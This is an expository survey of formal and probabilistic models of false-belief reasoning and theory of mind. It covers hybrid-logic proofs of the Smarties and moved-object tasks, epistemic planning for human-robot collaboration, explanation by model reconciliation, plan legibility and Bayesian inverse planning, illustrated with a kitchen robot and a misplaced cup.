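In another version, the experimenter asks what the child thought was inside before the tube was opened. The proof is the same, line for line, except that a stands for the earlier time instead of the mother. Line 1 means that the child deduced at that time that there were Smarties inside, which the child remembers. So working out what someone else would think has the same logical structure as working out what one used to think. Braüner expects tasks with the same structure to give similar results in experiments, and thinks any difference would need explaining.

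The proof does little besides shift perspective. Its premise already includes the mother's deduction, so the rules don't have to cover how a person gets from a label to a belief about the contents.

### The moved cup

The moved cup also involves the passage of time, so p becomes p(t), "the cup is in the cupboard at time t". Braüner uses three rules, where S reads "I see that":

$$\frac{S\varphi}{B\varphi}\ (R1)\qquad\frac{D\varphi}{B\varphi}\ (R2)\qquad\frac{B\varphi(t)\quad t<u\quad\neg B\neg\varphi(u)}{D\varphi(u)}\ (R3)$$

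People believe what they see and what they deduce. R3 is a *principle of inertia*, by which someone who believed φ at one time, and has no contrary belief at a later time, deduces that φ still holds. Hu and colleagues built a similar assumption into their memory function. Let t₀ be the time just before H leaves and t₁ the time after H returns.

```
1  @h S p(t0)         premise: H saw the cup in the cupboard
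2  t0 < t1            premise
3  @h not-B not-p(t1) premise: H has no contrary belief
   | 4  h             assumption: I am H
   | 5  S p(t0)       from 1 and 4
   | 6  B p(t0)       from 5 by R1
   | 7  not-B not-p(t1)  from 3 and 4
   | 8  D p(t1)       from 6, 2 and 7 by R3
   | 9  B p(t1)       from 8 by R2
   | 10 @h B p(t1)    from 4 and 9
11 @h B p(t1)         (Term)
```

Line 2 has no name attached, so Braüner relaxes the side condition to let statements about the order of times cross as well.

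The proof never mentions the drawer, so R could predict where H will search without knowing where the cup is. If H had stayed to watch, line 3 would be false and R could not use it. Line 3 is the only premise that differs between the two stories, and the proof assumes it rather than deriving it.

### Where the missing premise comes from

Braüner's 2014 version derives the absence of a contrary belief from what H failed to see. Write l(i, t) for "the cup is at place i at time t" and m(t) for "someone moves the cup at time t". The new principles are

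$$Bl(i,t)\wedge\neg Bm(t)\to Bl(i,t+1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Bm(t)\to Sm(t).$$

H keeps a belief about where the cup is from one moment to the next unless H believes that someone is moving it. H can come to believe that someone is moving the cup only by seeing it happen. R now needs the premise that H didn't see the move, which R can infer from H's absence. The second principle would fail if a neighbour phoned H about the move, and Braüner says that this principle holds only for this story.

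The two versions differ on the empty cupboard, a case that several earlier models couldn't handle. Suppose H comes back, opens the cupboard and sees that the cup isn't there. Under the 2013 rules, H then has a contrary belief, so R3 no longer applies and H's beliefs remain consistent. H never saw anyone move the cup, so under the 2014 principles H doesn't believe that anyone has, and still believes it is in the cupboard. But H also sees that it isn't. Braüner assumes that nobody believes both a statement and its negation, so R's proof contains a contradiction, from which anything follows in classical logic. The principle would need an exception for people who find the cup missing.

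The 2013 rules have their own difficulty once H shuts the door again, because R3 lets R carry forward a belief from any earlier time. If R supplies the premise that H doesn't believe the cup is gone, R concludes that H again believes it is there. If R instead supplies the premise that H doesn't believe the cup is there, R concludes that H still believes it is gone. The second premise is true, but R has to know that already.

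### Letting failure count as an answer

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen avoid having to supply the premise. Their book *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008) uses *closed-world reasoning*, which treats whatever a program fails to derive as false. As Braüner restates it, their principle of inertia is

$$B_a\,l(i,t)\wedge t<u\wedge\neg B_a\,\text{clipped}(t,i,u)\to D_a\,l(i,u),$$

where clipped(t, i, u) means that the object stops being at place i at some time between t and u. To apply this to H, the program tries to derive that H believes the cup has moved. It finds no record of H seeing the move, so the attempt fails, and the program concludes that H has no such belief.

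If R later learns that H was watching through the window, it adds that fact, the derivation succeeds, and R no longer concludes that H will go to the cupboard. In Braüner's classical logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so R would have to find the faulty premise and delete it. Closed-world reasoning is more convenient here, but it treats R's ignorance of what H saw as evidence that H saw nothing.

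Braüner describes Stenning and van Lambalgen's analysis as detailed but not a full formal proof. The analysis combines the evaluation method of logic programming with rules for belief from a very different system, and he points out that the two still need to be joined in a principled way. Under those rules, people also believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which his own proofs of the Smarties and moved-object tasks avoid.

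### One axiom for every agent and event

Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008), in *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology*, use the *event calculus*, a logic for stating which events start and end which facts. Their axiom of inertia, as Braüner reports it, is

$$C\,\forall a\,\forall f\,\forall t\,\forall u\,\big(B_a\,\text{holds}(f,t)\wedge B_a(t<u)\wedge\neg B_a\,\text{clipped}(t,f,u)\to B_a\,\text{holds}(f,u)\big).$$

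C means that the axiom is common knowledge, a stands for any agent, and f stands for any fact that can change. The definition of "clipped" adds the quantifiers "there is an event" and "there is a time". The axiom also requires the agent to believe that t comes before u, whereas Braüner's proof treats the order of times as a fact.

These quantifiers let one axiom cover H, the guest, the cup and the spoon. Braüner's 2014 principle has no quantifiers and covers only one object and one kind of action. He gives the example of heating a marble until it evaporates, which the principle omits. To allow for that, he would have to add the action to the principle and adjust the proof, whereas a modeller with quantifiers over events only has to state that heating ends the fact.

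Arkoudas and Bringsjord ran the reasoning in an interactive theorem prover, a program that builds proofs with a user's guidance. Bolander (2016) lists the result as an avatar in the online world Second Life that handles only first-order beliefs. Neither Arkoudas and Bringsjord's rules nor Stenning and van Lambalgen's include a perspective shift, in which the reasoner pretends to be someone else. Both sets of rules instead label each belief with its owner's name. Both approaches predict that H will go to the cupboard, so a robot that needs only the prediction could use either.

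All these proofs can help R explain itself. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), which draws on Arkoudas and Bringsjord's later work, requires a system to track what its human participants believe, correct them when necessary and justify the correction. R can take its justification straight from the premises that H last saw the cup in the cupboard and wasn't there when it was moved.

### Deriving the wrong answer

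The proofs for the Smarties and the moved cup show how someone can reach the right answer, and Braüner acknowledged in 2013 that they don't show what goes wrong when a child says "pencils". Braüner (2020), in *Incorrect Responses in First-Order False-Belief Tests*, proposes that these children leave out (Term) and reason from their own position. Let b be a child who saw the marble go into the box. By seeing and inertia, the child derives

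$$@_b\,B\,l(\text{box},t_2),$$

The child concludes, "I believe the marble is in the box." Every step is valid and the conclusion is true, but the child has answered a question about their own belief instead of one about the belief of Sally, the doll who did not see the marble being moved.

Braüner's evidence is that the mistakes are systematic. In a 1985 study by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, autistic children who failed the test pointed to where the marble really was, including on a second trial, when it was in the experimenter's pocket. Stenning and van Lambalgen distinguish between interpreting a task and reasoning from that interpretation, and Braüner uses this distinction to locate the error in the interpretation. Stenning and van Lambalgen trace autistic children's difficulties to executive function, the ability to plan and control a sequence of actions towards a goal.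 They call the rival idea, a deficit in theory of mind, "an important label for a problem that needs a label".

The derivation shows that a child can give the wrong answer without making a logical error. It doesn't explain why a child would take a question about Sally as a question about themselves, and any theory that says children report what they know predicts the same wrong answer.

Adults are harder to fit into this scheme. Braüner describes a 2007 study in which Susan Birch and Paul Bloom gave adults a version with four containers and asked how likely Sally was to look in each. Those who knew where the object was rated Sally as more likely to look there than those who didn't. With (Term), the true location plays no part in the reasoning, and without it the reasoner reports only the true location, so neither proof produces a small shift towards the truth.

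### A proof inside a proof

The earlier story, in which H secretly watches through the window while the guest, G, moves the cup, is almost the same as a standard test for children in which Sally peeks through a keyhole. *Second-order false-belief tasks* (Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya, 2016) solves this test by having the person who moves the object carry out the first-order proof. In the kitchen story, R puts itself in G's place and, reasoning as G, puts itself in H's.

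This needs a rule for reasoning inside someone's beliefs:

$$\frac{B\varphi_1\ \dots\ B\varphi_n\qquad\begin{array}{c}[\varphi_1]\dots[\varphi_n]\\ \vdots\\ \psi\end{array}}{B\psi}\ (\text{BM})$$

If ψ follows from φ₁ to φₙ alone, then anyone who believes those statements also believes ψ. R starts from three premises about G:

- G saw that H saw the cup in the cupboard.
- G saw that H saw nobody move it at that time.
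- G deduced that H didn't see the later move.

The last premise is true even though what G deduced is false. R assumes g and turns all three into beliefs of G's. The 2014 version of the moved-cup proof leads from their contents to "H believes the cup is in the cupboard". BM makes that conclusion a belief of G's, and (Term) brings it back to R as

$$@_g\,B\,@_h\,B\,l(\text{cupboard},t_2).$$

Repeating the construction gives beliefs of any order. The drawback is that under BM, G believes everything that follows from G's beliefs, an assumption the first-order proofs did not need for anyone.

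### What changes between four and six

Children usually pass second-order tasks at about six, two years after first-order ones. Some psychologists think children need only more processing capacity to pass the second-order tasks. Braüner and colleagues argue that children's concepts change, so that a six-year-old can treat beliefs as objects to reason with and put inside one another. In the first-order proof, Bp behaves like an ordinary atomic statement, and Braüner and Blackburn (2018) describe the reasoning as essentially propositional in *Formal semantics for the Sally-Anne tasks*. The second-order proof, by contrast, needs rules for reasoning about belief.

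Adding BM also makes it harder to check whether formulas can be true together, unless NP and PSPACE turn out to be the same class. The problem is NP-complete in the first-order system and PSPACE-hard with BM. These results describe the worst case over all formulas, so they don't measure how hard one short proof is for a child.

Since BM covers every higher order too, Braüner and colleagues suspect that children have no further rule to learn after age six. They expect this to be hard to test, because a child might fail a third-order task simply by losing track of it.

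In a training study, *Second-Order False Beliefs and Linguistic Recursion in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Polyanskaya, Eigsti and colleagues (2021) tested 62 autistic and 41 typically developing Danish-speaking children aged 6 to 16. They suspected that autistic children use nested sentences, such as "Desmond says that Molly believes that it is raining", to work out nested beliefs. Children who were better at producing such sentences scored higher on second-order false-belief tasks, even after controlling for age, grammar comprehension and working memory. When the researchers analysed the groups separately, they found this link only among the autistic children.

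They then randomly assigned autistic children to practise nested phrases, train their working memory or spend time interacting with an adult. Compared with the last group, practising nested phrases improved second-order scores by 0.21 standard deviations and memory training improved them by 0.74. In the logical analysis, nesting is the new element at this stage, but memory training helped more than three times as much. This fits the processing-capacity view better, at least for autistic children, who may solve these tasks differently from others.

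## Planning so that the human can follow

Once R has predicted that H will go to the cupboard, it still has to decide what to do. If the goal is for H to have the cup, R's plan may include steps that only H can take. R can't assume that H has agreed to those steps, so it has to create a situation in which H will choose to take them based on what H knows.

*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) defines plans that meet this requirement. The agents share a goal but never agree on a plan, and each works out their own part when it is time to act.

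### Anne, Bob and the key

In their example, Bob will borrow Anne's apartment while she is on vacation. Anne first plans to leave the key under the doormat, where Bob will pick it up and let himself in. Every step would work if someone carried it out, but Bob doesn't know where the key is, so Anne can't expect him to look there. She has to add a phone call to tell him.

Take the situation after Anne has hidden the key. In the actual world, w, the key is under the mat, and in another world, v, it isn't. Anne can tell these worlds apart and Bob can't. A state s consists of a diagram M and a set D of *designated* worlds, any of which might be the actual one. Agent i's *local state* designates every world that i can't tell apart from a world in D:

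$$s^i=\big(M,\ \{u : u\sim_i x\ \text{ for some } x\in D\}\big),$$

where $\sim_i$ links worlds that i can't distinguish. Doing this a second time gives $(s^i)^j$, which is j's view as i understands it. Engesser and colleagues call this step a perspective shift.

Bob's action is to try to take the key. If it is under the mat, he gets it, and otherwise nothing happens.

| Viewpoint | Designated worlds | Is Bob sure to get the key? |
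|---|---|---|
| The true state, $s$ | w | yes |
| Anne, $s^{Anne}$ | w | yes |
| Bob as Anne understands him, $(s^{Anne})^{Bob}$ | w, v | no |

An ordinary planner would check the plan from one of the first two viewpoints and accept it. Engesser and colleagues check each step from the viewpoint of the person who has to take it. Write $((a))\varphi$ for "action a is possible, and φ is certain to hold afterwards". If person $o(k)$ performs action $a_k$ and the goal is γ, the plan has to satisfy

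$$K_{o(1)}((a_1))\,K_{o(2)}((a_2))\cdots K_{o(n)}((a_n))\,\gamma.$$

This formula follows from two conditions. A plan with no actions succeeds only if the goal already holds. A longer plan succeeds only if the person who acts first knows that the first action is possible and that the rest of the plan will then meet the same requirement.

Trying to take the key fails as a one-step plan, because Bob doesn't know that it will work. With the phone call it succeeds:

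$$K_{Anne}((\text{tell Bob}))\,K_{Bob}((\text{take key}))\,\text{Has(Bob, key)}.$$

The call eliminates v, so Bob's local state now contains only the world where the key is under the mat. Anne doesn't have to tell him to lift the mat or unlock the door, since he can work that out himself.

Bob needs this knowledge only when his turn comes. In another example, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 and can pass it only to agent 2. At the start, agent 2 doesn't know whom the letter is for, so it can't verify the plan. Agent 1 can verify it because it knows agent 2 will read the name on the envelope.

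The requirement is strict because success must be guaranteed. A real Bob might lift the mat just in case, but the planner can't rely on that.

In a version of the moved-cup story that fits this framework, H knows that R has put the cup in the drawer or the cupboard but not which. If it is in the drawer, the plan "H takes the cup from the drawer" would work, but H doesn't know that, so R would have to tell H first. Alternatively, H could look in one place and then take the cup from wherever it turns out to be. A conditional plan, which specifies an action for each possible observation, can include this search. With two possible places, either one look or one announcement is enough to locate the cup. With five, H might need four looks, so a planner that minimises the number of steps in the worst case would have R speak.

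Planning for everyone's viewpoint took little time in some tests. The planner needed about five seconds on average to work out how to pass letters through networks of 50 people, but about two hours for a puzzle in which two card players must tell each other their hands in public without letting a third player learn who holds any card. Agents who plan separately may still choose incompatible plans. They then have to replan, and can end up doing so forever, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction.

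### A robot that plans around what people know

In *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021) put a planner of this kind on Pepper, the robot that had earlier tracked false beliefs about cubes in boxes. Their motivating example is a person who asks a robot to help find her glasses. If she has picked them up herself, a robot following the plan "find the glasses, then announce where they are" might tell her that they are in her hands, while a robot that takes her perspective can work out that she already knows. The goal also has to be common knowledge, because otherwise one of them might keep searching after the other has finished.

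In one demonstration, a robot and a person each wanted to know where a particular cube was. The cubes were in four closed boxes, and the robot and the person could each reach only two. The planner had the robot look into the boxes it could reach and tell the person if it found their cube. The robot didn't announce any other cubes, because the goal didn't require that. In the second demonstration, the robot and the person had to reach different squares of a small grid without talking. Each knew only their own destination, and a square could hold only one of them at a time.

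Part of the improvement over Engesser and colleagues' planner came from merging states that satisfy the same formulas. For example, when two agents take turns flipping a coin in private, merging keeps the number of worlds to at most two, one for heads and one for tails, instead of letting it double with every flip. In the grid problems no states could be merged, but the new planner was still 19 times faster on the largest problem that the older one finished within the 48-hour limit. With merging switched off, it was about 43 times faster on a problem with four agents and 16 squares.

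These figures measure computing speed, and Bolander and colleagues don't report how often the robot succeeded with people. In the demonstrations, only one participant could act at a time while the others stood still, and lights on the robot showed the person when to move. The planner also handles only knowledge, so it can't represent H's false belief in the original moved-cup story. In *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots*, a 2023 talk, Bolander listed "implicit coordination done right" among the open problems, by which he meant letting agents infer each other's goals from their past actions.

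### Planning problems that no program can decide

An ordinary planner with 20 yes-or-no facts has at most 2²⁰ (about a million) states to examine. Nested beliefs remove this limit, because two agents can have infinitely many combinations of beliefs about the same few facts. A search that tries shorter plans first will still find a plan if there is one, but if there isn't, it may never stop.

In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013), Aucher and Bolander proved that no algorithm can decide, for every epistemic planning problem, whether a plan exists. This holds even with only two agents whose knowledge obeys the usual rules, and even if actions change only what the agents know and not the physical facts.

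*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proves a sharper version by turning a well-known puzzle into planning problems. Each block in the puzzle has one string of digits on top and another on the bottom. The goal is to line up blocks, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows read the same. If block A has 0 over 01 and block B has 11 over 1, then A followed by B gives 011 in both rows. Logicians have long known that no algorithm can solve this puzzle for every set of blocks.

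For each set of blocks, Achilleos constructs a planning problem. Some actions extend two chains of worlds, one for the top row and one for the bottom. Others remove matching digits from the ends of the chains. A plan reaches the goal only if it removes both chains completely, so a planner that always gave an answer would also solve the puzzle.

One way to restore decidability is to let an action's conditions and effects depend only on physical facts. An algorithm can then always decide whether a plan exists, however deeply the goal nests beliefs. In 2023, Bolander listed a related case as open, in which actions change no facts but have conditions about what someone believes, without nesting. Achilleos proved that this case is undecidable. It is decidable for a single agent who always knows what it doesn't know, but a robot that plans around a human needs a model with at least two agents.

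The condition "R may announce where the cup is only if H doesn't already know" is of this kind, and planning with such conditions is undecidable. A designer can often leave this condition out. If R may always announce the cup's location but looks for the shortest plan, it will stay silent when H already knows, just as Pepper said nothing about the cubes that nobody was looking for.

*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) restricts knowledge instead of actions. Its axiom of commutativity requires that if R knows that H knows something, then H knows that R knows it. The paper proves that this makes planning decidable. But the axiom also rules out many of the situations that make another person's perspective worth tracking. Suppose R sees H watching the cup through a window, and H doesn't notice R. Then R knows that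 H knows where the cup is, but H doesn't know that R knows.

A designer can also limit how deeply the planner tracks beliefs. Bolander describes a method that finds any plan of up to u steps if it starts with beliefs to depth

$$k\ \ge\ c\,u+o,$$

where c is the greatest depth of belief in any action's conditions and o is the depth of the goal. The required depth grows with the length of the plan because each action can use up c levels. A four-step plan with c = 1 and o = 2 needs depth 6. The proven limit on running time is then a tower of seven exponentials, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. Real problems may take far less, but the guarantee offers little reassurance to anyone building a kitchen robot.

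### When the human is wrong about what actions do

The people in the examples so far lacked facts but understood how actions work. A person may also misunderstand the actions, so that the human's transition function gives a different next state from the robot's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the Fetch robot as an example. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may fall over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the body. Someone who doesn't know this will wonder why a robot asked to move a block is tucking in its arm.

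The robot's plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. If every action costs 1, the plan costs 4. The human expects the robot to skip the tuck, for a cost of 3. The two models differ in three ways:

- A: moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: moving requires a lowered body.
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the body.

The robot could tell the human any combination of these. Working through all eight gives:

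| What the robot explains | Cheapest plan in the human's updated model | Cost of the robot's plan in that model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | fails |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| A and B | 5 | fails |
| A and C | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 |

An explanation is *complete* if the robot's plan costs no more than any other plan in the human's updated model. With $C(\pi,M)$ for the cost of plan π in model M, infinite if the plan fails, and $C^*(M)$ for the lowest possible cost, the condition is

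$$C(\pi,\widehat M)=C^*(\widehat M),$$

where $\widehat M$ is the updated model. *Model reconciliation* is the search for a set of changes that achieves this, and the shortest such set is a minimally complete explanation. Here it is A alone. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation by the requirement that the robot's best plan also be best in the updated model.

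The shortest explanation may stop working if the human later learns B, because the robot's plan then seems to fail to a human who doesn't know that tucking also lowers the body. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation, which remains complete whatever else the human learns about the robot's real model. They give B and C as the example, but the table shows that A and C would work equally well. People may still prefer one to the other, because according to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value explanations differently even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

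The method also covers mistakes about facts, since each model includes the starting state. Suppose H asks R for the cup and sees R go to the drawer. This plan fails in H's model, but adding In(cup, drawer) to the model makes it work. If the drawer and the cupboard are equally close, the plan is now as short as any other, so the explanation is complete. But In(cup, cupboard) hasn't been removed, so H's model has the cup in two places, as happened earlier with a separate belief record.

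To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the human's model and changes one item at a time to match the robot's, planning again after each change. In tests on standard planning problems where the models differed in ten ways, the shortest complete explanations contained one to three changes. In a delivery problem with five differences, they contained four or all five. Ten differences allow 1,024 combinations of changes, and search time rose steeply with the number of differences. On one block-stacking problem, it rose from 18 seconds for three differences to 6,850 seconds, almost two hours, for ten.

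All this assumes that the robot knows the human's model and that the human can find the best plan in it. Chakraborti and colleagues also allow only changes that bring the human's model closer to the robot's. They point out that without this rule, the robot could search for a false explanation that makes its plan look good.

### Explanations tested on people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with a simulated search-and-rescue robot. The robot is inside a damaged building, and a commander outside has a map that doesn't show which routes the damage has blocked or opened.

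In the first study, participants took the robot's part and corrected the commander's map to justify a route. Most of the 12 who had no limit on how much to say marked every difference between the maps. Most of the 10 who had to say as little as possible produced minimally complete explanations. People can evidently explain plans this way, but many also added written comments, and some compared the route with a particular alternative or discussed costs. Participants were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.

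In the second study, 27 participants took the commander's role and judged whether each route was the best one or merely workable. They could give up a few points for an explanation, and those who did usually judged correctly. After a complete explanation the right answer was always "the best one", which weakens this evidence, because a participant who treated any explanation as reassurance would have done well. Other explanations covered only the actions in the plan, and on certain maps they could show only that the route was workable. Participants generally judged these cases correctly too, which suggests that they were reading the corrections.

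A robot can also avoid explaining by taking the route that the human expects, but on these maps that greatly increased the route's cost. The robot's best route had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, a compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one, and a route that already looked best on the commander's map had a cost of 16 and needed none. Even when the route looked best on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners.

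A robot may have less to explain once it has acted. A commander who sees it drive through a corridor marked as blocked on the map can work out that the corridor is clear.

### Making the goal easy to recognise

Someone watching a robot may understand its actions without knowing its goal. A *legible* plan makes that goal easy to tell apart from others the robot might have. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, point out that the robot has to judge legibility using the observer's version of its planning problem. They introduce a function, here called F, that turns the robot's problem into that version, with the actions, facts and goals the observer would attribute to the robot.

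For each possible goal g, their model of the observer computes

$$r(g)=\frac{\text{cost of the cheapest plan for } g}{\text{cost of the cheapest plan for } g \text{ that includes the actions seen so far}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the actions so far would be an efficient start towards g. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, the observer gives g a probability proportional to $e^{r(g)/\tau}$, where a smaller τ makes the observer more confident.

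Suppose the drawer is three steps ahead of R and one to the left, and the cupboard is three ahead and one to the right. R is going to the drawer. If it first takes two steps straight ahead, it can still reach either place in a total of four steps, so H gives each a probability of one half. If it instead steps left and then ahead, the drawer still takes four steps in total, but the cupboard would take six. The ratios are then 1 and 2/3, and with τ = 0.1, H is 97% sure that R is going to the drawer.

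Legible plans are often less efficient. In Persiani and Hellström's example, a scout robot searches a building while a commander follows its position on a map that shows no obstacles. The commander thinks the robot might be heading for any of the rooms. The robot takes a slower route over obstacles because that route stays away from the other rooms, which makes its destination clearer to the commander.

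To find such a plan, their program uses an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal. It translates each one with F and scores how well the observer could identify the goal after each step, averaged over the plan. It then subtracts a penalty for the plan's cost and keeps the plan with the highest score.

Persiani and Hellström tested this on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems from each and four possible goals per problem. Without the penalty, the chosen plans averaged 1.54 times the legibility of the lowest-cost plans and 2.09 times their cost. A small penalty reduced these figures to 1.16 and 1.36, and a larger one removed nearly all of the increase in both. Results varied widely between domains. When the observer missed a fifth of the information, legibility in the ferry problems rose by a factor of 1.99 and cost by a factor of 1.25. In the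 block-stacking problems, the factors were 3.03 and 5.84, because the robot could add loops of actions whose only use was to signal its goal. In the intrusion-detection problems, when the observer saw everything, the chosen plans were no more legible than the lowest-cost ones, which is an exception to Persiani and Hellström's claim that they could always increase legibility by accepting a longer plan.

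These factors compare scores from the program's own model of an observer, so they don't show how much more often a person would guess right. Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work. They cite a 2015 study by Anca Dragan and colleagues, in which people collaborated more fluently with a robot arm when its movements were legible.

The versions of F in the tests also only removed information, by dropping some of the actions or details that the observer would need, and none gave the observer a false belief. In the moved-cup story, F has to put the cup back in the cupboard, where H thinks it is. If R goes to the drawer for the cup, H will conclude that R wants something else. No other route will help, because every plan for fetching the cup ends at the drawer. R would have to tell H where the cup is before setting off. Persiani and Hellström exclude such cases by assuming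 that every robot plan has a valid counterpart in the observer's version.

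## Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour with probability

Persiani and Hellström's robot chose its movements by modelling an observer who guesses its goal. A robot can also be the observer. Suppose the robot R arrives late and sees only the human H's hand on the cupboard door. H may want the cup and wrongly believe it is in the cupboard, or H may want a plate. A possible-worlds model alone can't rank these explanations by how likely they are.

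*Bayesian theory of mind* ranks possible combinations of H's beliefs and desires by probability. R assumes that H plans actions from beliefs and desires, works out how likely each combination was to produce what H did, and uses this to infer how probable each combination is. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used this method to infer people's goals. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) added beliefs, including false ones.

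### Running the plan backwards

In the moved-cup story, suppose the door was ajar, and R thinks there is a 10% chance that H saw the move. If H saw it, H will go to the drawer with probability 0.95. If not, H will go there with probability 0.10, perhaps for something else. H then heads for the drawer. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{saw}\mid\text{drawer})=\frac{0.95\times0.10}{0.95\times0.10+0.10\times0.90}=\frac{0.095}{0.185}\approx0.51.$$

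R's probability that H saw the move rises from 10% to about 51%. It goes no higher because it started so low. If the cupboard was the only other option and H had gone there instead, the probability would have fallen to 0.6%.

This inference runs from behaviour to belief, whereas the logical update rules run from events to belief: H was out of the room, so H missed the move. R needs both kinds here, since the initial 10% comes from reasoning about the door. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, combine them in one formula. For a person who looks, updates a belief and acts once, it is

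$$P(B,D,P,S\mid A)\ \propto\ P(A\mid B_1,D)\;P(B_1\mid P,B_0)\;P(P\mid S)\;P(B_0,D,S).$$

S is the situation, P inside the brackets is what the person perceives, B₀ and B₁ (together, B) are the person's beliefs before and after looking, D is what they want, and A is the action. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination and scales the results so they add up to 1.

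In the example of the hand on the cupboard door, suppose there is an 80% chance that H wants the cup and a 20% chance that H wants a plate, which H knows is in the cupboard, and that 95% of the time H goes to where H thinks the wanted object is. R still assigns a 10% probability to H having seen the move.

| Did H see the move? | H wants | Probability before | Chance of going to the cupboard | Probability after |
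|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | cup | 72% | 95% | 77.9% |
| no | plate | 18% | 95% | 19.5% |
| yes | plate | 2% | 95% | 2.2% |
| yes | cup | 8% | 5% | 0.5% |

R's conclusions about H's beliefs and desires depend on each other. If H mentions wanting a plate, R drops the two rows where H wants the cup, and the probability that H saw the move returns to 10%, because anyone who wants a plate goes to the cupboard, whatever they know about the cup. Pepper would announce the cup's location in every row where H is mistaken about it. R can instead weigh the 78% chance that an announcement would be useful against the annoyance of an unnecessary one.

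### A planner with incomplete information

Baker and colleagues represent the person as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of an agent that acts without seeing the whole state. It has states, actions and a transition function, which may now be random, and adds probabilities for what the agent observes and rewards for what it achieves. The agent's belief b gives a probability b(y) to each way y that the surroundings might be. After observing o from position x, the agent updates it by

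$$b_t(y)\ \propto\ P(o_t\mid x_t,y)\;b_{t-1}(y).$$

This rule handles the case of the empty cupboard. Suppose H gives 90% to the cup being in the cupboard, 7% to the drawer and 3% to the table. H would not see an empty shelf if the cup were on it, so the cupboard's probability falls to zero and the other two scale up to 70% and 30%. These probabilities stay the same when H shuts the door, whereas Hu and colleagues' memory function brought the old belief back. The rule still fails if H was 100% certain that the cup was in the cupboard, because the other probabilities are then zero and cannot be scaled up. The same failure occurs when an update deletes the only world H considered possible.

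The 2011 model also includes a small chance that the agent fails to notice something in plain view. R can therefore allow for H having been in the room but missed the move. The agent chooses an action a with probability

$$P(a\mid b)\ \propto\ e^{\beta Q(b,a)},$$

where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action, minus the cost of the steps involved. A large β makes the agent almost always choose the best action, and β = 0 makes its choices random.

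### The food trucks

Baker and colleagues tested the model on animations of a student leaving his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, though it wasn't there. The model produced the same inferences, because hoping to find the Mexican truck explains both why he checked the far spot and why he turned back.

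The scenarios varied the buildings, the trucks present, the starting point and the path. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. The 2011 analysis compared the model's predictions with their average ratings, using correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
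| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Student never learns from what he sees | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The lower figure for beliefs fits Baker and colleagues' observation that reaching for a glass shows what someone wants more directly than any movement shows what they think is in it.

The 2017 paper reports 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. It describes the same design and the same numbers of men and women as in 2011, so this looks like a new analysis of the same data, not a replication. It also leaves out five scenarios in which no belief or desire would make the student's route efficient. Such scenarios accounted for most of the largest errors in 2011.

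A simple formula based on the student's movements, which did not represent beliefs, predicted the belief ratings almost as well, at 0.77. It had ten weights fitted to the ratings and did worse on desires, at 0.62. Baker and colleagues object that most of its predictions fell into two clusters, but its score still makes the belief ratings alone weak evidence that people reason as the model does.

Their second experiment distinguished the two explanations better. The 176 participants saw only a person's path and had to infer where three food carts were, knowing which food he preferred and that some carts might be closed. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a movement formula. R could learn about the kitchen in the same way. Say someone moved the cup to the dishwasher while R was charging. If H goes straight to the dishwasher to fetch the cup, R can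 infer that it is probably there. Pepper couldn't do this, because it assumed its own picture of the world was right.

### When the other person is modelling you

An ordinary POMDP treats other people as a source of random changes. If H might move the cup, that chance becomes part of the transition function, and R never learns anything about H. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, introduced the *interactive POMDP*, in which R's state includes a model of H:

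$$IS_R=S\times M_H.$$

S is the set of physical states and M_H the set of possible models of H. Some models are simple, such as "H opens doors at random". In others, H has beliefs and preferences and acts rationally on them. R's belief is a probability distribution over pairs of a state and a model. One such pair is "the cup is in the drawer, and H thinks it is in the cupboard".

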